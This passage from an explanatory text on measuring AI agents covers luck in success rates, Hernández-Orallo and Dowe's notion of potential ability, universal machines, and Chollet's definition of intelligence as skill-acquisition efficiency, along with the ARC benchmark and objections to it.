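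Luck is a separate problem, which more data does reduce. If an agent's chance of success stays at 55%, there is still about a 13% chance that it will complete at least three more of its last ten tasks than of its first ten. A rise from four successes to seven is therefore weak evidence of learning. The state-space model allows for luck through its noise term, but if tasks get steadily easier, its estimate of ability will rise unless the evaluator first corrects the scores for difficulty.

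### Potential ability

A buyer may care less about what an agent can do now than about what it will be able to do after some training. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that people usually judge animals, including humans, on what they could become. Many abilities appear only at a certain stage of development, and an animal's surroundings can speed up that development or spoil it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to describe machines in the same way, and they define this potential separately for machines that interact with their surroundings and machines that don't.

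In a simplified form, the potential of a system for an ability is a curve:

potential(t) = chance that the system has the ability after t units of experience drawn from D

D, the distribution of environments, specifies what the system may encounter and how often. The height of the curve shows how likely success is, and its steepness shows how quickly success comes. An evaluator must first define "has the ability", for example as completing at least 80% of a held-out set of repairs.

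Because a system can lose an ability, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe distinguish permanent from temporal potential. *Potential Properties of Turing Machines* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2012), an earlier report on the theory, calls the temporal kind "transitory". Suppose eight copies of an assistant each practise on 300 jobs. Five of them reach 80% at some stage, but two of the five later save bad advice and drop below it. The estimate of temporal potential is then 5/8. Only three of the eight kept the ability to the end, and 3/8 is an optimistic estimate of permanent potential, since some of those three might still lose it later. With eight copies, the 95% confidence interval around 5/8 runs from roughly 25% to 90%, so a precise estimate would need many more copies.

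The choice of D can matter as much as the choice of system. He and colleagues' method nearly mastered *Detective*, but on *Zork1*, another text adventure, the same pair of models had an area of only 0.14. It would be wrong to give that agent a single figure for "potential at adventure games" without naming the games it will meet. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also analyse the potential of environments. Someone designing a training course could put copies of one agent through each version of the course and compare how many acquire the ability.

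### A machine that could learn almost anything

Potential ability is puzzling if we set no limits on it. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer if first given the right input. Ordinary computers are universal, apart from their finite memory. A universal machine could therefore acquire any ability that some program could have. *Cognitive Development and Potential* raises the question of whether such a machine could acquire any ability if it is properly "educated" and we ignore speed, and whether the same holds for humans, who can also follow a program's instructions.

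In this sense the answer is largely yes, but that answer is no use to a buyer. "Education" here can mean installing the finished program, so a cheap laptop has the same potential as the best AI agent. A patient person with enough paper could also carry out a chess program by hand and play as well as it does. If the program takes a billion steps to choose a move and she does one step per second, each move will take her about 32 years.

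The idea of potential becomes useful again when it includes how quickly a system would gain an ability and how likely it is to do so. Suppose the laptop gets random input instead of a teacher. A particular 100-byte program has 800 binary digits, so the chance that it comes up first is 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴¹. The laptop could become good at repairing programs, but it won't do so on its own. An agent that learns to repair programs from 200 ordinary jobs has a potential that the laptop lacks. It can be stated as the level reached, the time and practice allowed, the source of the practice jobs, and the amount of help from people.

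Even universality can be temporary. A universal machine may receive an input that makes it behave like a pocket calculator from then on, whatever other input follows. The computer scientist Chris Wallace suggested measuring the probability that a machine stays universal however much random input it receives. In *Universality Probability of a Prefix-Free Machine*, Barmpalias and Dowe proved that this probability can't be calculated even by a machine that could tell whether any program will ever stop, which no program can do in general. This is an extreme case of permanent potential, and a good reason for evaluators to settle for measuring whether a system keeps an ability for its next 100 jobs.

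Ability and potential are also hard to separate over short periods. *Cognitive Development and Potential* observes that every ability is a potential, since it describes what a subject would do if given a task. An agent that reads a manual halfway through a repair and then succeeds has learned something, but most people would say that it could do the job. Whether this counts as ability or potential depends on whether the time limit allows enough time to read the manual.

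### The efficiency of acquiring skill

Potential ability does not distinguish a system that learns well from one that was well prepared beforehand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to scoring systems on skill alone because a developer can raise skill as far as it likes with built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and so probably has a general ability to learn, but a chess program may owe all its skill to the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet argues that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range.

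He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. His formula, much simplified, averages the following over a range of tasks:

skill × difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had before it started learning, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalising is harder when the test situations differ more from those in practice. Suppose two assistants reach the same skill at equally difficult repairs. A had 10 units of priors and used 40 of experience, while B had 90 of priors and used 10 of experience. A is twice as efficient, since it used 50 units in total and B used 100. Yet B needed only a quarter as much practice, so it may well have the higher potential in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's sense. B is the better choice for a buyer who wants a good assistant by next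 month, while A is the better one to study for a researcher looking for a better way to learn.

The formula is hard to apply. Chollet defines its terms with algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in data by the length of the shortest program that produces the data, and no general procedure can find that length. Outsiders also can't estimate a commercial model's priors, because they don't know what was in its training data. A model that seems to learn a new programming language from three examples may be an excellent learner, or its training data may have included the language's manual.

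Chollet's practical answer was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to rely only on knowledge close to what humans are born with. If all test-takers start with much the same knowledge, differences in score should reflect learning. But developers can train their models on thousands of similar puzzles, which restores the advantage the design was meant to remove, and on the later ARC-AGI-3 the software around a model could handle much of its memory. Critics have also questioned how much a solved puzzle reveals, since a system may solve one without having grasped the concept behind it. In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell built an alternative set that tests each concept, such as "inside" or "above", with several puzzles.

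Others would reject the penalty for priors altogether. Legg and Hutter's definition, which rewards success across many environments, gives full credit to an agent that starts with all the knowledge it needs. A foal walks within hours of birth and a child takes about a year, but it would be strange to say that the foal can't walk because it had so little to learn. This objection is convincing if Chollet's measure is supposed to describe ability, but much weaker against his actual aim, which is to predict how a system will cope with tasks its makers didn't prepare it for. Chollet accepts that a skill score is the right measure when people want the system only for the task exactly as specified.
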